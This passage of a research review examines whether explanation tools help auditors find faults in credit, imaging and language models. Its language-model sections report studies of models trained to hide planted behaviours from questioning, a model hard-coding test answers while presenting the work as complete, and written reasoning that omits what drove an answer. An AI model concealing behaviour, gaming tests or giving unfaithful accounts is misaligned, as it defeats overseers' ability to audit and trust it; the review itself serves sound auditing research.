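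The ratings of the normal model make the result look slightly better for two of the methods. Unwarned participants who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the normal model a 4 and the faulty one a 3, so they seem to have noticed something. Those who saw influential training images gave both models a 3, which suggests general caution. One-point differences may not mean much, though, because warned participants who saw no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the normal one, for no obvious reason. The participants were also not professional auditors: 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 were unfamiliar with the subject.

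Studies of clinicians give little reason to expect experts to do much better. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) cites a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication in which explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor recommendations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. The model had no planted fault, so the experiment measured how much heatmaps help in everyday use, not how well they help users catch errors.

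### A machine reader instead of a human one

People may overlook information that an explanation contains. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) responded to Adebayo and colleagues by using a classifier in place of the human reader. For each of three artifacts (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy on this test. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and means the classifier found nothing useful in the explanations.

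On a dataset of simple shapes, the overall accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 for heatmaps, 0.80 to 0.89 for influential training images and 0.71 to 0.74 for extracted concepts. The results for images without the artifact matter most for discovery:

| Artifact | Image's class | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Contaminated | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
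| Square | Other | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Stripe | Contaminated | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Stripe | Other | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Noise | Contaminated | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Noise | Other | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

So the explanations contained traces of the fault even when the artifact was not in the image. In heatmaps, these traces appeared mainly for the contaminated class, so an auditor who looked at other classes would have had much less evidence. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often cannot perceive these traces.

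They also found a weakness in the earlier measures. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise had a known-signal score of 0.965, against 1 for perfect heatmaps. The problem does not affect every dataset, since Adebayo and colleagues had reported similarities close to zero for random images. But because it can occur, a similarity score needs a benchmark from the same kind of image.

The reply shows that the information exists, but it does not give the auditor a way to use it. The classifier was trained on 70 models with the fault it was meant to detect, and the test used new models with the same kind of fault. An auditor could train such classifiers for common faults in medical images, such as tags, borders and scanner marks, and run them all on each new model. That could be worthwhile, but it would still only check for faults the auditor already suspected.

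### Can commercial tools explain credit models?

All of these experiments used images or sound. The most extensive evidence on credit comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study from FinRegLab, a US non-profit research centre. It evaluated tools from seven technology companies along with open-source versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. The researchers used real credit-bureau records to train two simple models with 44 features and two complex models with 652 features, a gradient boosting model and a neural network.

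In one task, each tool had to name the four features that contributed most to the refusal of each of 3,000 applicants. To check the answers, the researchers looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on those features and tested whether the model would refuse them too. They also changed the four features in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. The averages for the complex models were as follows.

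| How the tool chose the four drivers | Similar applicants the model would accept | Change in predicted risk | Applicants accepted after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions towards refusal | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 | 2% |

The best tools clearly identified features that mattered, while those based on LIME did little better than chance. On the logistic regression, a simple model, LIME did much better, lowering the predicted risk by more on average than SHAP did. This makes sense, since LIME approximates a model with a linear one.

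One small choice in using SHAP, ranking features by the absolute size of their attributions, made a large difference. For the two tools that did this, 15–24% of similar applicants would have been accepted. Such a ranking can list a point in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her. If the refused applicant in the wages-and-savings example were compared with all customers, the ranking would show her wages as the main driver of the refusal, although they raised her score.

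In another task, each tool had to identify ten features driving the disparity between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. To test each feature, the researchers resampled the data until it had the same distribution in both groups, then recalculated the minority group's acceptance rate as a fraction of the majority's. This ratio rose by 0.17 on average for tools that considered both a feature's importance to the model and its association with race, but by only 0.06 for three tools that ignored importance. One of these three looked for the features that best predicted race, which the model may not use. Resampling also shifts every feature correlated with the one being tested, so the improvement is not due to that feature alone. When the researchers changed the ten features directly, the ratio improved for only 41% of the answers based on SHAP.

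Even good tools often disagreed. On the complex models, two tools that used SHAP in the better way shared an average of only 1.8 of their four drivers of refusal. Many disagreements were between closely related features, such as different measures of late payment, and shrank when the researchers grouped these features. A bank can't use the report to pick a product, because the researchers masked the companies' names and changed the masks between sections.

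Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knew the true drivers, so they could only compare the tools with one another and with random or closely correlated features. They planted no fault and told every tool what to look for. The evaluation is good evidence that some tools can describe a refusal or a known disparity. It does not show that any of them would have drawn attention to the old application form, unless the form was among the top four reasons for someone's refusal.

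### Has the picture changed since 2025?

Tests on tabular data have not come much closer to discovering unsuspected faults. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares attribution methods on artificial data and two public datasets, one of them about credit, and finds that no method is always best. It recommends choosing a method by its measured accuracy rather than its reputation. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) finds that attribution size did not identify the hiring decisions that had been changed. It proposes separating possible proxies for protected attributes from legitimate qualifications, then altering the proxies to see the effect on each decision. This is a better test than reading attributions, but the auditor has to decide beforehand which features might be proxies.

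There has been more progress with other kinds of data, mostly from methods that search many cases for a pattern. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious correlations in audio data, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The detection system looked for concepts that recurred in the explanations. It clearly named three of the four sounds and described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut. This is evidence of discovery because the system produced the descriptions itself. However, five planted correlations are a small sample, and a distinct sound is closer to a hospital tag than to a blurred background.

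*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) takes a similar approach to images. It divides each image into segments, averages the heatmap within each one and collects the results in a table for the whole dataset. The tables revealed shortcuts that barely affected accuracy, so ordinary performance tests could have missed them. The approach depends on the segmentation separating the shortcut from the rest of the image. When Adebayo and colleagues tried automatic segmentation, it isolated the tag in only 25% of their examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

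A heatmap of a test image cannot highlight the cause of an error when the cause is something missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to tell sheep from cows with the help of a planted patch, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. The heatmap highlighted the sheep, so the researchers had to trace the prediction back to regions of the training images to find that the missing patch had caused the error.

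*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, also uses the training data. For each candidate cue, such as a word that often accompanies a certain label, it selects the training examples that contain the cue but have a different label. If the model predicts the cue's usual label more often for these than for examples without the cue, and a statistical test confirms the difference, the method tests the cue further with altered texts. The first test requires examples that contain the cue but lack its usual label. If every X-ray of one class had a tag and no other X-ray did, no such examples would exist, and the auditor would have to make some by pasting the tag into X-rays of other classes.

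An auditor of a credit model has an advantage over an auditor of an image model, because her features already have names. The form version, for example, is a column with a value for every applicant. With 652 features, she can change each one in turn for a sample of applicants and list the ones that affect the score, without suspecting any of them beforehand. Testing pairs of features is harder, because there are 212,226 of them. If the form version is on her list, she will know that the model uses it, but she may still need someone who remembers when the bank used the old form to tell her why that is a fault.

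## Do explanations help to audit and monitor language models?

Suppose the bank replaces its application form with a letter, and a language model reads each letter and recommends approval or refusal. The auditor can no longer test the columns one at a time, because a letter has no columns. She can still edit a letter and run the model again, but she could try an unlimited number of edits, so she needs some idea of what to change. Three kinds of explanation might help her decide.

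Descriptions of internal activity are the most varied kind of explanation. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and several tools translate these into a form people can read. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into patterns with labels such as "government regulation". An activation oracle is a second language model that answers questions about the activations. The logit lens shows which words the model would rank highest if it stopped at an intermediate layer.

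A circuit is a subset of the model's internal connections that an analyst believes produces a particular behaviour. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text many models produce before their answer. It is the easiest of the three to monitor because a team can read it for every decision without access to the model's internals.

### An agent looks for hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools that read or alter a model's internal activity with tools that use only its inputs and outputs. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on example conversations that showed it and others on invented documents that described it. They then used one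 of two methods to train each model not to reveal its behaviour under questioning, which made 56 models in all.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

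| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words, many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations (Petri) | No | 30.9% |
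| Honesty steering | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the model out of its role as an assistant by making it continue raw text, write a message a user might send, or begin its answer with words somebody else chose. These tools worked well only when a helper model wrote up to 100 different prompts at a time and the agent received all the results. The worst tool, honesty steering, alters the activations in a direction meant to make answers more honest.

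Whether the five internal tools helped depended on the model's training. For models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, the tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations and given the same concealment training. After the stronger concealment training, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with the tools than without them. In the hardest group, models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

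Tools that examine a model's internals clearly helped in some cases. In one group of runs, the agent detected a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. But it detected the opposition in 15 attempts with each of two tools that needed no internal access.

These percentages do not measure how reliable an agent's verdict is. Every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent was told to look for one, so the benchmark cannot show how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a normal model. A run could also count as a success when nine of the agent's ten guesses were wrong, so a human auditor who received such a list would still have to test each item.

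### Why did good tools help the agent so little?

The researchers also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a model read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses. In another, a classifier was given the hidden behaviour and judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not improve the agent's results.

The agent sometimes failed to use its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it had the basic text-completion tool, it never called that tool. Other tools distracted it. Under honesty steering, models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the agent followed these leads. When the agent read summaries of automated test conversations, it questioned the model directly only about a third as often as when it had chat alone.

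The agent also struggled to turn evidence into a hypothesis. One model, when given an impossible programming problem, hard-coded the answers to the test cases and presented this as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder returned a good clue, patterns about input and output formats in competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. The clue is obvious to anyone who already knows the answer, so a test with an informed classifier is weak evidence of whether a tool would help someone discover the behaviour. Similarly, a trained classifier could detect the traces in heatmaps that people could not.

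Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the choice of supporting software may matter less as agents become more capable. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a stronger agent might make better use of the same clues. But a stronger agent would help with the hardest group only if the tools produced useful clues there too.

### When the model's own explanation is false

An auditor has little need for internal tools if she can ask a model why it did something and get a true answer. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore controlled how truthful the answers were. Their task is similar to the credit example. Each case lists ten named fields as text, and the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether to buy a car. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to follow randomly chosen decision trees that used one to four of the fields. A third of the copies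 learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields, and a third were not trained to explain their decisions.

An AI agent saw the model's decisions on ten random cases and had to predict the model's decisions on another 90. The table shows the percentage of those 90 that the agent predicted correctly with different kinds of extra information.

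| Extra information | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
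| No agent: vote among decision trees that fit the ten cases | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

True explanations helped more than any internal tool, and false explanations were slightly harmful. The only internal tools that helped consistently were two feature attribution methods, gradient attribution and its refinement, relevance patching.

The researchers turned each tool's output into a score for every field and examined what these scores depended on. Whether the rule used a field accounted for about 56% of the variation in the relevance patching scores, but only 2% in the logit lens scores. Nearly half the variation in the logit lens scores came from which field was being scored. The logit lens mostly picked up what the model had read, whereas relevance patching reflected what the model used to decide.

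The last row of the table weakens the case for internal access. It shows the results of a program that used no internal information and took a vote among decision trees that fit the ten cases. The program came within 0.2 to 3.1 points of relevance patching, though it had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a tree. A better analysis of the same ten decisions could therefore have produced part of the gain from looking inside the model.

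Relevance patching looked better for finding the relevant fields. On a score that penalizes both missed and wrongly named fields (100 is perfect), it reached 78 for models without explanation training, compared with 62 for the agent that had only the ten cases. Its advantage in predicting decisions was also larger, about ten points, when the agent saw only three cases. Limiting the number of cases is artificial, however, because anyone with the weights needed to compute gradients can also run the model as often as they like. They could change one field at a time, as with the credit model, instead of relying on ten random cases.

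### Predicting what an edit will do

Both benchmarks use behaviours that researchers planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked instead for unexpected behaviours that had arisen on their own. They judged an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how a model's behaviour will change when its input changes.

In one of their examples, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). Its explanations usually gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. An investigating agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else. The error then appeared in one of 30 answers, down from 26 of 30, which showed that the parameter names had caused it.

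The researchers collected thousands of such experiments, mostly on prompts from real conversations, and turned them into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was 15 points or less. They excluded cases in between. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true, either unaided or with up to five calls to an internal tool.

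Across 1,294 claims about Gemma, the predictor had an AUC of 0.814 without tools, 0.810 with an activation oracle, 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder and 0.808 with a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a free-form description of an activation. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this did not help.

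The descriptions typically mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 claims in which the edit did matter, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in three. In another example, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting in the description of a different software tool. Without the internal descriptions, the predictor correctly answered that changing the default would make a difference. The descriptions were about listing famous streamers, so when the predictor was given them, it concluded that the change would make no difference.

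This fits *Pando*, where tools that described a model's input also failed to show what information the model was using. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradient attribution, which did work in *Pando*, so their result is not evidence against internal access in general.

Supporters of these tools often recommend them for suggesting hypotheses rather than confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this use on four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. The published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, and usually in far more. There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have included hints. Still, an auditor could reasonably ask a language model for possible causes before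 paying for access to the internals.

She could then test the list directly. A complete investigation, with 10 to 15 edits, cost about $2 in fees for the investigating model. The researchers accept that predicting an edit's effect is not useful in itself, because anyone can run the edit. They intend their test as a stand-in for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for the harder ones, though the two may require different tools.

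### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

In *AuditBench*, internal tools raised the agent's success rate with some models that had planted behaviours. With natural behaviours, the tools helped on some claims, were misleading on others and brought no overall gain. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this difference to the planting. Intensive training on one narrow subject leaves that subject active inside the model even in unrelated conversations, so a tool can detect it as an anomaly. A natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, which the auditor can already read.

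Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, provide evidence that the method of planting matters a great deal. They planted three harmless behaviours in small language models, such as a preference for Italian dishes and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used several training methods and adjusted each until the models with a given behaviour showed it about equally often. Activation oracles still revealed the behaviour at very different rates:

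- 41.1% on average for models that the researchers had trained directly.
- 10.8% for the subset of these models in which they had worked the behaviour into a normal stage of the model's training.
- 16.3% for models that had learned the behaviour second-hand, by training on the answers of another model that had it.

A success rate on models made by one method is therefore a poor guide to success on models made by another. Mixing unrelated material into the training data, a common way to make planted behaviours more realistic, did not reliably make them harder to find. The study does not establish which method produces the most realistic behaviours, because nobody knows how easy it would be to detect a similar fault that had not been planted. Its models had only about one billion parameters, and a planted preference for Italian food may leave different traces from deception.

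The internal tools also generally did best when they could compare a model with a version that lacked the behaviour. An outside auditor seldom has such a version, as with the faulty X-ray classifiers. A monitoring team that keeps old versions of its model can make the comparison if the fault is new.

The two sets of results differ in the task as well as in whether the behaviour was planted. The agent in *AuditBench* had to guess a general disposition, while the predictor in the later study had to judge the effect of one edit. To find out how much of the difference in results comes from planting, someone would have to test planted and natural behaviours with the same task.

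### Thousands of circuits for one behaviour

Unlike the descriptions, circuits are meant to explain how one step inside the model leads to another. Mahale tested whether different analysts would arrive at the same account of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the key to", where the right continuation is "Anna".

The model has 32,491 connections in the form used for the analysis. To find a circuit, an analyst must choose how to disable a connection, how to measure the damage and where to set the threshold for accepting a circuit, among other things. Mahale took every option from published work and ran 15,840 combinations. More than half yielded no claim because no circuit met the threshold, and 7,561 yielded one. A fixed program wrote each claim, stating which layers the circuit mainly used (early, middle or late) and how many parts of the model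 it involved.

The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. This is the flip rate, the probability that two analyses picked at random give different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of analyses, n is the number that give a particular claim, and the sum runs over the claims. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five name the early layers, three the late layers and two the middle layers. Of the 45 pairs of analysts, 14 agree (10 + 3 + 1) and 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 69%.

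Mahale also proposes a "filability" rule for deciding whether a claim is stable enough to go into the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. The most common claim must appear in at least 1 − α of the analyses, where α is the share allowed to disagree. With α set at 20%, eight of the ten analysts would have to agree. Only five named the early layers, so that claim would fail. If eight did agree and the other two shared a different view, the claim would pass, although 16 of the 45 pairs of analysts (36%) would still disagree.

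In the experiment, the most common claim, at only 41.1%, was that the behaviour came from many parts of the model, mainly in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it came from a few parts, mainly in the late layers. The measure of damage was the most influential choice, but even with that measure fixed, the flip rate was 59.4%.

The median pair of circuits had only 4% of its connections in common, and two circuits got the same sentences right hardly more often than chance would predict, so the circuits were not interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism.

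Circuit size is a more serious complication. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%, against 42.3% for randomly chosen connections, so circuit discovery picks up something real about the model. Even when the claim also left out size, analyses disagreed about the layers in 27.1% of pairs.

Many of the small circuits also accounted poorly for the behaviour. A third of all claims came from circuits with only ten connections. The smallest circuits got about 51% of the sentences right, roughly the rate expected from guessing between the two names. A careful analyst might discard such circuits, so 73.2% probably overstates the disagreement a regulator would see. The largest circuits performed much better and all gave the same claim. Random circuits of that size also gave that claim, because they touched every part of the model, so the agreement reveals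 very little about how the model works.

The rule measures whether analyses agree, which doesn't show that their conclusion is correct. A method that always named the early layers, whatever the model, would pass every time, just as a badly chosen cluster centre makes SHAP values perfectly stable. The result also depends on which analyses count as defensible, and under Mahale's protocol the organisation that files the claim declares them. The experiment covers one task and a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. Mahale planned to repeat the experiment on a second small model but had not yet done so.

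### Internal evidence from the wrong case

Even sound internal evidence helps only if the person or system writing the audit report uses it properly. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as the writer. In each of 60 cases, it read a passage from a law or policy on AI, identified the issues and cited evidence for its findings. Yoo varied the evidence but kept the passage and instructions the same. Some evidence packages contained notes on the passage, and others described the internal activity of another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. In a control condition, Yoo used descriptions from a different case without telling the writer.

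The experiment produced 600 reports under ten conditions. Human reviewers scored 240 of them from 1 to 5, with these averages:

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

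All 60 reports in the control condition got the maximum score for misuse, which means they cited irrelevant evidence, but 39 were still largely correct, scoring at least 4 for correctness. Only three of these 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The writer could get the right answer from the passage and then attach unrelated internal evidence.

A reviewer who checked only the conclusions or counted citations would have missed this. Reports cited about 10.1 pieces of evidence when the internal evidence came from the right case and 9.7 when it came from the wrong one. The writer cited the sparse autoencoder's readable labels especially often, using more than 90% of those available in each condition.

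Internal evidence had little chance to be useful in this task because the passage already contained the answer. That may explain why even the right evidence weakened the reports when it came without notes. The writer was also a small model, and Yoo did not test whether human auditors make the same mistake. Audit teams can still easily copy the control by occasionally giving their report-writing system evidence from the wrong case. If the system cites that evidence just as confidently, its citations of the right evidence deserve little weight.

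### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what drove its answer by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint influences the answer, checking whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the reasoning did so in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. The rate also varied with the type of hint. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of hints involving the grader but only 24.2% of those that tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

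These percentages also depend on how acknowledgements are detected. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A search for explicit wording found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of them, and the same search combined with language-model judges found one in 82.6%. A separate, stricter judge, which required the hint to play a real part in the reasoning, accepted 69.7%. If a monitoring team switched from the second method to the third, its measured rate would drop by about 13 points without any change in the model.

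A monitor learns more when a model's reasoning mentions an influence than when it doesn't. Suppose an irrelevant detail in the letters changes 100 loan recommendations. If models acknowledged it as often as the hints, the reasoning would mention it in about 40 of those cases for the model that acknowledged hints least often, and about 90 for the model that did so most often. Even 40 mentions could be enough to alert a team that reads all the reasoning. But if the reasoning in one applicant's case doesn't mention the detail, that is almost no evidence that the detail didn't affect the recommendation. And a detail that the model hardly ever mentions could affect every decision without the team noticing.

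It is also hard to tell whether an answer depends on the reasoning at all. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning. They measured how much less likely the answer became and subtracted the effect of the same replacement at other tokens. The resulting score, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged between 0 and 0.12 across the layers of 11 mostly small models. A low score does not prove that a model ignored its reasoning, because the information may already have moved to other tokens in earlier layers.

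Explanations requested afterwards were no better in tests by Karvonen and colleagues. Models' ordinary explanations of their own behaviour did not help five other models predict the effects of edits. Special training made the explanations more specific, which helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones because the details were often wrong.

An auditor can still learn from what a model's reasoning omits by comparing the reasoning with experiments. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions but do not appear in its reasoning. In one test, a language model acted as the loan officer for 2,500 synthetic applications. The method proposes candidate factors, tests statistically whether each one affects the decisions, and excludes those that the model mentions. This suits the bank's letters because a language model can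 suggest edits that the auditor would not have thought of, although the search will miss any factor that neither of them proposes.

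## Can an auditor check explanations supplied by the company being audited?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers computed the explanations themselves. An outside auditor often can't, because the bank keeps its model secret and sends her the explanations along with the decisions. If the bank is honest, its explanations can save her a lot of testing. If she can't assume the bank is honest, she needs a way to check the explanations, and how well she can do that depends on what else the bank lets her see.

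### How much testing can honest explanations save?

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) works out how many queries an auditor needs with and without explanations. In its protocol, the auditor and the provider agree on an explanation method in advance. The auditor submits a case of her choice, and the provider returns the model's decision and an honest explanation of it. She can then submit another case, or stop and answer the audit question with yes or no. She knows the type of model, such as a linear model or a decision tree, but not its details.

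The audit question has to concern a **testable property**, meaning that the answer must be the same for any two models that give the same output for every permitted input. For example, an auditor can test whether a change of postcode can ever change the decision, but not whether the bank collected its training data lawfully, because models trained on different data can behave identically. Testability also depends on which inputs the auditor may submit. In the earlier example of a feature and its exact copy, the auditor could not find out which of the two a model uses by submitting real applicants' data, but could by submitting a made-up applicant with different values for them.

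Yadav and colleagues study feature sensitivity, which is defined using pairs of cases that differ only in one feature, such as the postcode. A model's sensitivity to that feature is the share of all such pairs in which the two cases get different decisions. If the share is zero, the auditor must always report that the model is not sensitive to the feature. If it is above a chosen level ε, she must, with probability at least 1 − δ, report that the model is sensitive. For shares in between, the definition does not constrain her answer.

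Without explanations, she can test random pairs and answer yes as soon as two decisions differ. If the share is ε, the chance that n pairs all fail to show a difference is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This falls to δ when n is about

(1/ε) × ln(1/δ)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, she needs roughly 300 pairs, or 600 applications. The method works for any type of model.

If the model is linear, one counterfactual can replace all 300 pairs. Suppose a model adds 2 points for each unit of wages, ignores a numerical rating of the postcode, subtracts 1 point for each unit of debt, and approves anyone with at least 10 points. Its weights are (2, 0, −1). An applicant with wages of 3, a postcode rating of 7 and debt of 6 scores 0. The nearest approved case has wages of 7, the same rating and debt of 4. The step from the applicant to that case is (4, 0, −2), which is twice the weights.

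The shortest step is always parallel to the weights, because only movement in that direction changes the score. Any sideways movement would make the step longer without adding points. The auditor can therefore determine with certainty from one query whether the postcode has any weight, by checking whether its entry in the step is zero.

This works only if "nearest" refers to straight-line distance. If the bank looked for the smallest total change, it would report a counterfactual with wages of 8 and unchanged debt, because a change of 5 is less than 4 + 2. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the model ignores debt.

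Anchors can be much less useful. Suppose a linear model uses only wages, and the auditor knows that higher wages help an applicant. Once she has seen the model refuse someone with wages of 40, she learns nothing new from the rule "everyone with wages of 40 or less is refused". In the worst case, an audit with anchors takes about as many queries as learning the whole linear model without any explanations. Ordinary anchors did better in the experiments. On census data about income, the auditor needed less than half as many queries with them to estimate the model's weights at least as accurately.

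For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of conditions that led to the decision. The auditor checks whether the path includes the feature of interest. If it does not, she changes a value to reach another branch and looks again. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree, but the averages were far lower. These are the results for the largest trees that Yadav and colleagues tested:

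| Data and feature | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit card default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

All these trees contained the feature, so the table shows how much work it takes to find the feature when it is present. To be sure that a tree doesn't contain it, the auditor would have to rule out every branch. A tree can also split on sex and then reach the same decision on both sides, so when the auditor finds such a split, she should change the applicant's sex and run the model again to confirm that the decision changes.

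### Where the guarantees stop

The single-query result is a theorem about linear models. For more complex models, even an honest explanation may reveal nothing about how the model treats other people. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, consider a user who has seen one prediction and its explanation. They call the explanation informative if, on a random sample of other cases, it rules out some pattern of decisions that the prediction alone did not.

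By this definition, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A deep enough tree can give the applicant exactly the same score and attributions no matter how it treats everyone else in the sample. SHAP values become informative if the auditor knows the tree is shallow. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods and show that collecting a finite number of explanations does not solve the problem.

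Ordinary training probably rarely produces such awkward trees, so the result matters most to an auditor who has no reason to trust the provider. It also suggests that auditors could address the problem by demanding evidence of the model's simplicity along with the explanation, such as a limit on the tree's depth or on how fast the score can change as an input changes.

Explanations can also fail to reveal proxies. A single counterfactual could show the auditor that a linear model uses the postcode, but not that the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity.

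### What if the provider may be lying?

Providers can shape the explanations they supply to make their models look better. If a provider answers every query using a model other than the one it has deployed, the auditor can't detect this from the answers alone. Yadav and colleagues therefore suggest that a trusted third party hold the model and answer the auditor's queries. The auditor could also compare the answers with decisions that real customers received.

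An auditor can check explanations more easily if she trusts the decisions and doubts only the explanations. A single query shows whether a counterfactual changes the decision, but testing whether it is the nearest one that does is harder. She can try cases closer to the applicant, and if any is approved, the counterfactual is not the nearest. If none is approved, a closer approval may still exist, and for some types of model a complete search would take too much computation.

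She can check an anchor by sampling cases that fit the rule and counting how many get the stated decision. With n cases, the chance that her estimate is wrong by Δ or more is at most

2 × exp(−2Δ²n)

The auditor needs about 740 cases to be within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to be within one point. For the same ε of one per cent, she could have tested the postcode directly with 300 pairs and no explanations. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors who expect dishonesty to use random testing instead of requesting and verifying anchors.

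### Checking explanations against past decisions

Some auditors can't submit their own cases to the model. A consumer group, for instance, may have only the letters that banks sent to its members. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked how many such letters the group would need to check whether the explanations match the model.

They treat a local explanation as a region around the applicant plus a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions there. With an anchor, the region is a box and the rule is a constant, such as "refuse". With LIME or a gradient, the region is a small neighbourhood and the rule is linear. The local loss at case x is the chance that the rule gets someone in the region wrong:

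loss(x) = P( rule(x′) ≠ model(x′), given that x′ is in the region of x )

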